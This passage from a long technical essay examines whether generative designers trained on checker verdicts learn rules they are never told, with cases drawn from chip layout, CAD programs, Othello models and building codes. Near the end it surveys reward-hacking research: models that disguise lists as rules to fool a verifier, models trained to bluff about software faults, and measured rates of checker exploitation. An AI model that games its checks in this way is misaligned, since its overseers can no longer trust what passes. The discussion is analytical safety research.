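Wang and colleagues warn in *DiffPattern-Flex* that if the rules are extremely strict and complex, the legaliser may not find a solution in a reasonable time. Zhou, Korrapati and colleagues (2024), in *PatternPaint*, had already encountered this problem with the full set of sign-off rules for one metal layer of Intel's 18A process. Those rules allow only certain widths for some wires, and the permitted spacing depends on the widths of the neighbouring wires. A solver that adjusts distances gradually works poorly when only a few values are allowed.

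PatternPaint has no legaliser. It starts from one of 20 legal layouts, erases about a quarter of it and has an image-generating model fill the hole. A clean-up program then moves the new edges onto the original layout's grid lines where they nearly match. Zhou and colleagues generated 20,000 patterns with each method, using two image models:

| Method | Legal patterns | Attempts per legal pattern |
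|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' system | 0 | – |
| DiffPattern with an extended legaliser | 4 | 5,000 |
| Image models with no training on the layouts | 1,251 and 1,479 | 16 and 14 |
| The same models after training on the 20 layouts | 2,336 and 1,630 | 9 and 12 |

The third row comes closest to a designer that does not know the rules, since the models were taken directly from general image generation. But their input always included most of a legal layout, and the clean-up program reused that layout's dimensions. Without clean-up, none of the patterns passed. Much of the information about the rules must therefore have come from the starting layouts.

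DiffPattern's four legal patterns don't show that legalisers fail on real rules in general. Zhou and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 layouts, about a tenth as many as in the original experiments. Their extended legaliser covered only some of Intel's rules, so it couldn't guarantee compliance with the rest.

DiffPattern was also slower, taking 38 seconds per pattern while PatternPaint took about one. Including the time spent on rejected patterns, PatternPaint's best model needed about 9 seconds of computing per legal pattern and DiffPattern needed about 53 hours. Zhou and colleagues also found that the solver succeeded less than half the time on topologies larger than 60 by 60 cells, even with the three simple rules. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 *DiffPattern* paper, which reports no failures in more than 100 million attempts on larger grids. Zhou and colleagues wrote their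 own version of the solver, which may explain some of the difference.

Newer processes have still more rules. *SCALE* (Ho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a process below 2 nm with thousands of them, including hundreds that apply only in certain arrangements of shapes. Factories keep these conditional rules confidential, so a general-purpose model is unlikely to have learned them from public data. Such a model may therefore have almost no information about the rules when it designs chips, even if it has learned the building codes for stairs.

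Ho and colleagues gave AI agents real layouts with violations to repair. The agents could run a checker after every edit, and they had advice from a second model fine-tuned on layouts and their violations. For each case, this second model received the violation report and a description of the relevant rule. With its advice, the best agent repaired 97% of 100 cases. This rate isn't comparable with the acceptance rates for new patterns, because the agents were fixing local faults in existing layouts.

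### Changing factories with the rules inside

The legaliser's rules are easy to change because it reads them as separate values, and a designer can read them the same way. *CleanRoute* (2026) describes a program that enforces the design rules as it draws the wires in analog circuits. Its developers moved it to another manufacturing process, SkyWater's 130 nm, by replacing only the rule values. All 20 test layouts passed DRC, and the median running time was 1.4 seconds. The competing programs couldn't run on that process because their source code fixed the arrangement of layers and the device structures.

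This further weakens the convenience argument for withholding rules, because a firm can easily change factories even when the designer knows the rules.

Replacing values works only if the new factory has the same kinds of rules. A new kind of rule normally requires a programmer to write new constraints. *AutoDRI* (2026) automates this step for standard cells, the small reusable blocks of a digital chip, by translating design rules written in ordinary language into constraints for a layout solver. Tools like this reduce the cost F of putting the rules into usable form, whether the constraints go into a legaliser or the designer itself.

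## Training a designer on rejections: how violations fall

A frozen designer loses what it learned from its rejections when the session ends. Training makes that learning permanent by using the checker's verdicts to change the designer's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it produces. The designer's acceptance rate can then rise even though nobody has told it any of the rules.

### How a rejection reaches the weights

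The simplest method is to generate many designs, discard those that the checker rejects, and fine-tune the designer on the rest, which means training it further so that it produces more designs like them. The designer never trains on the rejected designs, which makes some faults hard to remove. Kim, Thonet and colleagues discuss a model that must never write the word "bad" in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024). They expect that fine-tuning would need a huge dataset, because no example shows the model what to avoid.

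The method also produces too few training examples when p is low. In one experiment, a language model had to include the word "amazing" in a short text, which it did 0.23% of the time. At that rate, 800,000 attempts yield only about 1,840 usable texts. Fine-tuning eventually stopped improving the model.

Developers can also train on the rejected designs directly. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training example is a pair of designs for the same task, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

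Reinforcement learning goes further by repeatedly collecting new verdicts on the designer's latest work. A common version has four steps:

1. The designer produces a group of designs for one task.
2. The checker scores them, for example by taking off a point for each violation.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each design's score.
4. It makes designs with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

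Suppose four stairs have 0, 1, 1 and 2 violations, and each violation subtracts one point. The average score is −1, so relative to the average the stairs score +1, 0, 0 and −1. Training favours the legal stair and discourages the one with two violations. If all four stairs fail, a penalty per violation can still separate those with fewer violations from those with more, but a pass-or-fail verdict gives them all the same score and the designer learns nothing. With pass-or-fail verdicts and groups of 16, a designer whose chance of acceptance per stair is p = 0.09 gets at least one acceptance in 78% of groups. At p = 0.00019, this happens in about one group in 330.

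### The closest designer that always passes

Let m(x) be the probability that the original designer produces design x, and q(x) the probability that the trained designer does. The usual measure of how far training has moved the designer is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here in bits:

D(q‖m) = Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x) / m(x)]

It is zero when the two designers behave identically, and it grows as the trained one favours designs that the original rarely produced.

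Many different designers could pass every time. One of them is the original designer conditioned on acceptance, which is what rejection sampling produces. Call its probabilities g(x). They are m(x)/p for designs that pass and zero for the others. If q never fails either, m(x) = p × g(x) for every design it produces, and therefore

D(q‖m) = Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x) / (p × g(x))] = D(q‖g) + log₂(1/p)

A divergence is never negative, and D(q‖g) is zero only when q and g are the same. The closest designer that always passes is therefore the original conditioned on acceptance, and its divergence from the original is log₂(1/p).

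| Original designer | p | Each accepted design becomes | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes half the time | 0.5 | 2 times as likely | 1 bit |
| Random English stairs | 0.09 | 11 times as likely | 3.5 bits |
| Plain autoencoder for chip patterns | 0.00019 | 5,263 times as likely | 12.4 bits |

These numbers measure how far the designer's outputs shifted, not how much of the rules it could state. Picking out one rise limit from 128 equally likely ones takes 7 bits, but a designer whose stairs already pass half the time needs to shift by only one bit to pass always. A designer that draws the same legal stair every time has usually shifted by far more than log₂(1/p), but it may have learned nothing except that stair.

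Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) shows the ideal result of training with this penalty when the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result multiplies the original probability of every accepted design by e^(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, which would raise an acceptance rate of 9% to 99.95%, but one of 0.019% only to 81%. As β approaches zero, the ideal result approaches g.

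Training often ends up with a narrower range of designs than g. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute this to the direction in which reinforcement learning measures divergence, D(q‖g). Producing any illegal design makes this divergence infinite, while dropping half of the legal designs (by probability) adds only one bit. A stair designer could therefore settle on a few reliably legal stairs and stop producing many other legal ones that suit particular houses better.

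Even so, reinforcement learning may disturb a designer's other skills less than imitation does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained language models on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward left their scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while fine-tuning on outside examples lowered them. How far a model diverged from the original on the new task predicted much of the loss. They argue that reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of outputs the model already produces, whereas outside examples can move it arbitrarily far from the original. Fine-tuning on a designer's own accepted designs should do less harm than using outside examples, since those designs also come from the original model.

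Ordinary fine-tuning can't guarantee compliance because, as Kim and colleagues point out, it never reduces any token's probability to exactly zero. They also prove that for some rules no efficient language model can match g exactly, unless P = NP. They therefore keep the checker and train the model only to fail less often. Their training raised the acceptance rate from 0.23% to 41.6% for "amazing", and from 0.5% to 30.6% for stories that had to turn from a sad opening to a happy ending. The version they recommend begins with a prompt that asks for the desired property, which developers can't use if they don't want the designer to know the rules.

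### NVCell and its one flip-flop

Earlier programs that learned to route wires mostly ignored the design rules. In *NVCell*, Ren, Fojtik and Khailany (2021) at the chip company NVIDIA applied reinforcement learning to the rules. Their system lays out standard cells, and a library for one manufacturing process can contain thousands of them.

The competing method treated layout as a mathematical optimisation problem, which required writing every design rule as an equality or inequality. Ren and colleagues saw avoiding this work as the main advantage of reinforcement learning. A separate program could analyse the layout and supply a reward, so the agent would not need the rules in analytical form.

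NVCell first places the transistors. A search program then generates many ways of wiring them together, and the agent repairs each candidate by adding short pieces of metal to the lowest wiring layer. At each step, the agent receives the current wiring and the positions of the violations, so it learns from more than a pass-or-fail verdict. It gets a small penalty for each piece it adds and a large reward for each reduction in violations.

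Ren and colleagues trained the agent on a single flip-flop, a cell that stores one bit, starting each round from a different random wiring. The trained agent then worked on all the other cells they tried. Their explanation is that violations occur between nearby wires and form the same local patterns everywhere, so the agent can learn most of what it needs from one cell wired in many ways. Violations of a building's escape-route rule don't form such small, repeating patterns, so a designer trained on one floor plan would probably do less well on others.

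The complete system produced clean layouts for over 92% of more than 1,000 cells. About 15% of these were narrower than the versions already in the library, and under 2% were wider. The agent was only partly responsible for the clean layouts, because it repaired only the lowest metal layer, which had the most difficult rules. The router avoided other violations as it drew the wires. Ren and colleagues don't report how many cells would have passed without the agent.

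NVIDIA later added other sources of knowledge to NVCell. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization* (Ho and Ren, 2024) describes a second version with one model that predicts whether a placement can be wired and another that learned from clean layouts which transistors to group together. Ho and Ren tested the grouping model on 17 complex cells for a 2 nm process. Training it on 124 clean layouts from that process led to legal layouts for 13 cells, while training it on 512 layouts from an older 5 nm process led to legal layouts for 16. In this small test, the larger training set helped more even though its layouts followed older rules.

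Ho and Ren then had GPT-3.5 revise the groupings, with advice from experienced designers in its prompt, and all 17 cells passed. The advice was about arranging transistors, not about the design rules, so the model still worked largely without knowing the rules. But the improvement came from this advice, and the researchers did not train the model on rejections.

### Learning from bad examples

In *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data*, Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues (2023) tested training on rejected designs in a dozen engineering tasks. Some constraints came from bodies such as the American Concrete Institute and the European Enhanced Vehicle-Safety Committee, so these tasks are more like regulated design than most experiments in this area.

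They used generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces designs and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Training adjusts the generator until the discriminator takes its designs for real. Normally, all the real examples are legal. In the existing method for using rejected designs, the discriminator learns to treat them as fakes too (two classes). Regenwetter and colleagues made them a third class and also rewarded the generator for variety. The table gives the percentage of generated designs that broke a constraint in half of the tasks:

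| Task | Legal examples only | Two classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Pressure vessel | 1.30 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| Concrete beam | 1.03 | 0.16 | 1.14 |
| Car body in a crash | 4.78 | 1.92 | 3.84 |
| Bicycle frame | 4.77 | 2.85 | 5.46 |
| Ship hull | 93.97 | 93.54 | 92.05 |

The two-class method had a lower average violation rate than ordinary training in all 12 tasks, and eight of the differences were statistically significant. It often achieved this by producing a narrower range of designs. The three-class method produced more varied designs than the two-class method but reduced violations less.

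In 11 of the tasks, ordinary training already produced legal designs at least 94% of the time, so a developer could have just discarded the failures. Ship hulls were the only task where rejection took many attempts, and the best method only reduced the average from about 17 to 13. Always producing legal hulls would take a shift of about 4 bits. Kim and colleagues achieved most of the shift required for "amazing", which was more than twice as large, so log₂(1/p) is a poor guide to how hard a set of rules is to learn.

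Rejected designs can be very efficient training data. In a simple two-dimensional test, a network trained on 16,000 legal points broke the constraint 11.9% of the time. With 1,000 legal and 1,000 illegal points, the rate was 2.0%. With legal points alone, increasing their number from 1,000 to 16,000 did not lower the rate.

A designer also seems to learn more from its own failures than from artificial ones. Regenwetter and colleagues trained networks to draw light, stiff structures in which all the material had to be connected. When the networks trained only on legal examples, 32.8% of the structures had loose pieces. Adding structures to which a program had attached floating fragments cut this to 28.2% with two classes and 17.6% with three. When the bad examples were instead rejected outputs of an ordinary generator, the rate fell to 15.5% with two classes and 14.8% with three. Real failures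 tend to be nearly legal, so they show more precisely where the boundary between legal and illegal designs lies.

### Programs that build 3D parts

The largest reductions come from systems that write programs to generate solid 3D parts in computer-aided design (CAD). A program is invalid if it crashes or produces no usable solid, which is a much simpler test than checking a design against a building code or a chip factory's rule deck.

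Kolodiazhnyi, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *cadrille*, trained a model to reconstruct parts from pictures or from point clouds, which are sets of points measured on an object's surface. After teaching it with about a million example programs, they applied reinforcement learning. An invalid program cost 10 points, and a valid one earned up to 10 points depending on how closely its part overlapped the real one. They also tried DPO, using pairs of programs that the model had written earlier. The table gives the percentage of invalid programs:

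| Input | Before | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, DeepCAD parts | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Pictures, Fusion 360 parts | 3.2 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Pictures, scans of real objects | 7.7 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Point clouds, scans of real objects | 5.9 | 2.6 | 0.2 |

This stage of training used only pictures, but the failure rate for point clouds fell almost as far as the rate for pictures. The training included none of the scans, so the model hadn't merely memorised valid programs for those objects. With about 11,000 of the hardest training examples, 6.3% of programs for pictures of scanned objects were still invalid, and the rate reached 0.1% only with about 53,000 examples.

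In 2026, a system for reading engineering drawings reached similar rates. Joglekar, Regmi and colleagues (2026), in *Ortho2CAD*, started with a small open model from the Qwen family, fine-tuned it on example programs for DeepCAD parts, and then used reinforcement learning. The reward was the overlap with the correct part, and an invalid program simply scored zero. They compared it with GPT-5.5, which they didn't train. In one version, GPT-5.5 could repair programs that failed and compare drawings of its part with the original. The table gives the percentage of valid programs for 100 drawings of each kind:

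| Drawings | Qwen, untrained | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning | GPT-5.5, one attempt | GPT-5.5 with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCAD | 70 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| ZeroToCAD | 58 | 95 | 100 | 88 | 100 |
| Fusion 360 | 58 | 96 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Fusion 360, dimensions added by hand | 51 | 87 | 100 | 93 | 100 |

A model that scores perfectly on 100 drawings could still have a failure rate of up to about 3%. The starting examples also mattered. When Joglekar and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ZeroToCAD programs instead, its validity on DeepCAD drawings fell from 70% to 43%. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that outside examples can damage a model's existing skills.

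A model can also learn to write valid programs without getting the part right. On the drawings with dimensions added by hand, all the programs from the model trained by reinforcement learning were valid, but their average overlap with the correct part was only 0.30. GPT-5.5 with repairs scored 0.75.

### Training once or rejecting forever

The break-even condition for supplying the rules also works for training, with the cost of training, T, in place of the cost of preparing and updating the rules. If a candidate still costs g to generate and c to check, raising the acceptance rate from p₀ to p₁ pays for itself over n designs if

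n × (g + c) × (1/p₀ − 1/p₁) > T

Training itself requires many attempts. If the designer generates K candidates during training and the checker examines them all, T is at least K × (g + c). The prices then cancel, and the smallest number of designs that could justify the training is

n = K / (1/p₀ − 1/p₁)

| Training | Attempts K | Acceptance rate | Designs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, "amazing" | 800,000 | 0.23% → 41.6% | 1,850 |
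| Joglekar and colleagues, dimensions added by hand | 110,000 | 87% → 100% | 740,000 |
| Kolodiazhnyi and colleagues, pictures of scanned objects | 17 million | 92.3% → 99.9% | 206 million |

The last two rows cover only the reinforcement-learning stage, and their K is the number of training examples multiplied by the number of passes over them and the group size. All three rows leave out the computation needed to update the weights. Joglekar and colleagues' whole reinforcement-learning stage took 100 hours on four high-end graphics cards.

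Discarding invalid programs takes only about 8% more attempts, so almost nobody would produce enough parts to justify training cadrille for validity alone. But training also raised the average overlap for pictures of scanned objects from 56% to 65%, which a validity check can't do.

Retrying also stops helping when the same inputs keep failing. An earlier model, CAD-Recode, wrote invalid programs for 9.8% of scanned objects when given one attempt. If its attempts were independent, two would have left under 1% of objects without a valid program, and ten practically none, but the actual figures were 1.7% and 0.3%. After reinforcement learning, cadrille failed on 0.2% with a single attempt. For a firm that can't skip difficult sites, the share of cases that keep failing may matter more than the average number of attempts.

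Whether training is possible still depends on how long each check takes. Getting 800,000 verdicts takes less than a day at a tenth of a second each, but would take about 46,000 years at three weeks each, one after another. If a public office does the checking, a developer would have to train against a substitute, such as a program that encodes the rules or a classifier trained on the office's past decisions. Regenwetter and colleagues tried a classifier as a filter for ship hulls. They estimated that an ordinary generator with this filter would take 33 times as long per hull as their trained generator, though the filtered hulls would be much more likely to comply.

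Training may also have to be repeated when the rules change, and rejections reveal only changes that make the rules stricter. Suppose a firm trains a stair designer in Grand Island, where steps may be 203 mm high, and moves it to Boise, where the limit is 196 mm. Rejections will soon show that something is wrong. If the firm instead moves a designer from Boise to Grand Island, the designer's stairs will keep passing, and it will keep to the 196 mm limit unless it still occasionally tries a taller step.

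## What a designer trained on rejections knows about the rules

Suppose that a developer trains a stair designer on the verdicts of Boise's checker until nearly all its stairs pass. The designer now keeps its steps at or below 196 mm, although nobody has given it that number. Whether it "knows the rule" depends on which of four things one means:

| What the designer might have | How to test for it |
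|---|---|
| A tendency to comply on familiar cases | Count how many of its new stairs pass, in houses like those it trained on |
| An internal representation of the rule | Find the limit in the network's internal activity, change it there, and see whether the steps change height |
| The ability to state the rule | Ask for the tallest step allowed, and compare the answer with an untrained copy's |
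| Knowledge of the institution behind the rule | Ask who enforces the limit, who is exempt and how an owner can appeal |

A designer can have one of these without the others. A network that outputs only coordinates can't state the rules, and Vasileva's language models often broke constraints that they could have quoted from the prompt. The evidence from training so far concerns only compliance. NVCell's agent complied with the rules on cells it wasn't trained on, but neither that result nor the log₂(1/p) measure establishes what it had learned about them.

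### Learning limits from a checker's labels

For years, chip researchers have trained neural networks to predict design rule violations. In *Design Rule Violation Hotspot Prediction Based on Neural Network Ensembles*, for example, Zeng, Davoodi and Hu (2018) used them before the slow final stage of wiring to predict where violations would occur. These networks evaluate layouts instead of designing them, but they learn from the same kind of data as a designer trained on rejections.

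Francisco, Lagare and colleagues (*Design Rule Checking with a CNN Based Feature Extractor*, 2020) started with 50 legal memory layouts by student teams. A program made 5,000 randomly altered variants, and an ordinary design rule checker marked the violations. The researchers then cut the layouts into more than 250,000 images, each 200 nm square, and trained a network on the images and labels alone.

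A network trained on violations of a single rule caught 92% of them in images it had not seen, but it also flagged about 28% of the legal images. If 1% of the images in a real layout contained a violation, only about 3% of its warnings would be correct. A designer who knew the limit only this roughly would have to leave a generous margin to comply reliably.

With three rules (a minimum wire width of 28 nm, a minimum spacing of 36 nm, and 45 nm at the ends of wires), the network began to memorise its training images. Francisco and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of layouts they started with, which were all memory designs. A more varied set might have given a sharper result.

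### Legal moves without a rulebook

Board games allow a closer look inside the network. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so whether a move is legal depends on all the moves so far.

In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small language model, OthelloGPT, to predict the next move from lists of Othello moves. They never gave it the board or the rules, yet over 99% of its moves were legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it also made legal moves in branches of the game that were not in its training data, so it wasn't just repeating memorized games.

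Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board inside the model using probes, small classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that the probes misclassified 26.2% of squares in an untrained network but only 1.7% in the trained one.

A complicated probe can mislead, because it might compute the board from the list of moves instead of reading it from the model. Two findings make this unlikely here. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that when Li and colleagues edited the internal board, the model chose moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one. Very simple probes also work if they label discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared such a probe with one that received only a record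 of where discs had been placed, without the colour changes. The probe of the model's activity identified 98.6% of squares correctly, and the probe of the record identified 80.8%. With black and white labels, the model's activity gave no better results than the record.

The latest study, *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), looked for the rules as well as the board in the model's internal activity. It divided illegal moves into those on occupied squares, those that trap nothing, and those that would be legal only for the other player. Simple probes distinguished legal from illegal moves, and also the three kinds of violation from one another. Detection was much weaker without labelled examples. A score based on how far the model's internal activity shifted between moves ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time, or 75% in the best variant, where guessing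 would give 50%. A developer testing whether a designer has learned a rule will therefore probably need the checker to label violations.

This learning took a lot of data. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model from scratch on computer-generated games. After two million games, between 8% and 16% of the models' moves were illegal. With the full set, which Cao and colleagues put at 20 million games, the rate fell below 0.1%, but it was still 3% to 6% when the models had to produce two moves in a row.

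All these models learned from legal games, much as a designer might learn from approved buildings. Rejected designs could make learning faster, since Regenwetter and colleagues found that a thousand illegal examples helped more than many thousands of extra legal ones. A limit on step height is also far simpler than the rules of Othello.

### Stating a rule that no document contains

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, asked whether removing dangerous facts from a model's training data is enough if hints remain scattered across it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and hidden cities, which were labelled only with codes like "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, and no training example named the hidden city or asked what it was. When asked, the model named the correct city 56% of the time on average. It could also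 answer questions about the hidden city's country and its food.

In another experiment, the model was trained only on inputs and outputs of 19 unnamed arithmetic functions, one pair at a time. It could write correct definitions for most of the simple functions but did worse on those that combined multiplication and addition. In a separate training run on other functions, it did well on ones that added an unusual number, such as 883. When the training data mixed two functions without naming either, the model identified the two functions more often than chance but did poorly overall. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both models.

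Models can also describe habits they learned in training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code could state that its code was insecure.

A limit on the rise is a simple function that turns a height into a pass or a fail. If a language model can infer "add 883" from scattered examples, it can plausibly infer "at most 196 mm" from scattered verdicts. The slope limit would be harder to infer because it combines two dimensions. These experiments used models that are several generations old, so they probably understate what a current model could infer.

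### Near-perfect output from a wrong map

Other experiments show that a model can follow rules almost perfectly without having recovered them. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. A turn is legal if a street leads that way from the current intersection. Nearly 100% of the models' predicted turns were legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

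Two further tests gave very different results. The researchers first tried to draw a map from the routes each model generated. Even the best model's map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They then forced detours by replacing some turns with the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability. With no detours, 99% of the shortest-route model's rides were valid. Replacing 1% of turns cut this to 66%, and replacing 10% cut it to 6%. For a model trained on random wandering, 51% of rides were still valid when three-quarters of the turns were replaced.

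Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, have since looked inside these models and found that the one trained on random wandering has an accurate map after all. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the model's internal activity at least 90% of the time. When they changed the model's internal record of the taxi's position, the next turn usually changed to suit the new position. The model made illegal turns mainly because it lost track of the taxi's position on long, unusual rides. Strengthening the internal signal for the correct position raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

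The models trained on efficient routes had no such map. The same measure was 12.7% for the model trained on shortest routes and 17.1% for the one trained on routes with some random variation, even though the second model was as large as the one trained on wandering. What a model learns about the rules therefore depends heavily on how widely it has explored. This matters because reinforcement learning can make a designer settle on a few reliable stairs. Such a designer may pass every time in ordinary houses yet have learned little about where the limits are.

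Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they trained a model to predict planets' orbits, which it did almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity and searched for a formula that matched its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's law, and three didn't include distance.

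In the same paper, models that had learned Othello often drew the wrong board when asked to reconstruct it, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the right one. Training had rewarded them for predicting moves, and they had learned enough of the board to do that. A designer trained on verdicts has a similar incentive to learn only which stairs pass.

Failures like the one in physics can depend on how developers build the model. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, gave a model continuous coordinates instead of 7,000 separate bins and added noise during training. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces. They already knew which law they were looking for. Even so, a developer who hopes a designer won't learn a rule can't count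 on the model's structure to prevent it.

Searching for failures is a harsher test than counting them in ordinary cases. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) wrote programs that chose legal chess moves to steer a model into an illegal one. All of their models made illegal moves in this test, though some training methods and datasets helped considerably.

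### When the limit moves

A person who knows that Boise's limit on step height is 196 mm can design for Grand Island by using 203 mm instead. A designer that has only learned a tendency to draw lower steps can't adapt this way, because it has no explicit limit to change. Francisco and colleagues' network has the same problem, since a new spacing limit would require new labels and more training.

Much of what a designer has learned might still apply after the move, though. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained models on games played under more than one set of rules. Edits to the models' internal board that the researchers worked out for one version of Othello were nearly as effective in another, so the models apparently used much the same picture of the board under different rules. Similarly, a stair designer could keep what it knows about rises and slopes and have to relearn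 only the limits.

Even when a model is told a numerical threshold, it may not follow it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested 12 versions of open language models on questions they should answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold. Adding a line about how to abstain raised the share of abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more often, but abstentions fell by 0.8 percentage points.

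Models do respond to a changed standard in some settings. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), language models judged whether content was safe under a written policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, almost all in the right direction, but just moving the exceptions elsewhere in the text also changed 6% to 9%. If a designer seems to know a limit, one can therefore test it by changing the limit and seeing whether its designs change to match. Nobody appears to have done this with a designer trained on one city's rejections.

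### Learning the checker's gaps

Suppose the checker measures only the first flight of a staircase. A designer trained on its verdicts has no reason to make the upper flights comply, and may learn to save space by making them too steep. Its staircases would pass every time, but it would have learned to exploit a gap in the checker. In reinforcement learning, this is called reward hacking.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of toy trains, some going east and some west, and asked for a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". The checker tested only whether the answer gave the right direction for those trains. Some models listed the eastbound trains instead of finding a rule, and GPT-5 sometimes disguised its list as a rule.

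The researchers detected this by renaming the trains, which breaks a list of names but not a real rule. Out of 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 nano used the shortcut in 368, GPT-5 mini at its highest effort in over 80, and GPT-5 in four. Models that, as far as outsiders can tell, had not been through reinforcement learning with automatic checkers never used it.

To test whether the checker was responsible, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model and changed only the checker. The model trained with the weak checker began exploiting the gap about halfway through training, and by the end it scored about 3.5 points higher, on a scale of 10, than it would have with renamed trains. The model whose checker renamed the trains during training showed almost no difference. A building checker could do something similar, such as rotating a plan or renumbering its rooms before checking it again.

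Incomplete tests create a similar gap. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a model that has to say whether software contains a fault. Tests can confirm a fault but can't prove that there is none, so a checker that relies on them rewards the model for calling faulty software correct whenever they miss the fault, and training can then teach the model to bluff.

Models differ widely in how often they exploit gaps. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Some models tried to change a task's constraints instead of meeting them. *SpecBench* (2026) cites the benchmark as showing that reinforcement learning raised the rate from 0.6% to 13.9%. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that a model's behaviour in one setting didn't predict its behaviour elsewhere, so a good record on one kind of task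 is weak evidence about another.

The type of checker matters too. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared the scores that models received during mathematics training with a stronger model's judgement of the same answers. The two diverged when the checker was a fine-tuned language model, but not when it was a program with fixed rules. This is a problem for a developer who can't wait three weeks for each verdict and instead trains the designer against an imitation of the public office. The designer may learn the imitation's mistakes, and the office will then reject its buildings.

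Developers can look for gaps in the checker before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes testing it with many varied inputs to find wrong answers that it accepts. Developers can also audit some of the accepted designs during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses such audits to derive a correction, which reduced exploitation and increased correct answers in simple simulated tasks. Both methods require someone who can recognise a bad design that the checker has passed.

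### What a verdict can and can't reveal

These experiments suggest that a designer will soon learn a geometric limit even when the limit is withheld. A well-trained designer will act on the limit and may represent it internally. If the designer is a language model, it may also be able to state the limit.

However, the designer cannot learn facts about institutions, such as who checks the plans, from pass-or-fail verdicts that depend only on the stair's shape. Suppose two cities both cap the rise at 196 mm. In one, a city official checks the plans and owners can appeal to a board. In the other, a private insurer checks them and its decision is final. Every stair gets the same verdict in both cities, so no amount of training on those verdicts could show the designer which city it was in.

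This protection fails if the verdict depends on more than geometry. South Carolina's higher limit for masonry would show up as an unexplained exception for certain materials. If human reviewers are stricter on some days or more lenient with certain applicants, the designer can learn something about how the office works from their verdicts. Detailed reports can reveal much more, since they may cite a section of the code, name a department or explain how to request a variance.

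A language model can also fill in the rest from what it learned in earlier training. Treutlein and colleagues' model inferred from distances that an unnamed city was Paris, and then that the food there was French. A designer that had inferred a 220 mm rise and a 42-degree slope might similarly recognise the English guidance and recall how building control works, though none of these experiments tested that.

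The effect of withholding the regulations therefore depends mostly on what the designer learned before the first rejection. Hiding the code's text from an off-the-shelf language model achieves little, because its training data probably already covered building officials. A designer trained only on technical material, as in Hubinger's "STEM AI", could learn the limits from terse verdicts without learning anything about officials or appeals. That would preserve most of what the safety argument requires.

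Gaps in the checker are the main exception. They affect which designs pass, so even a bare pass or fail can reveal them. A designer that exploits them has learned something about the process that evaluates it, which is close to what Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to prevent. It may be safer for the designer to learn the actual limit than to learn what the checker misses.

### Keeping the limits out of the designer

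If a developer wants to keep even the geometric limits out, there are three main options, which can be combined.

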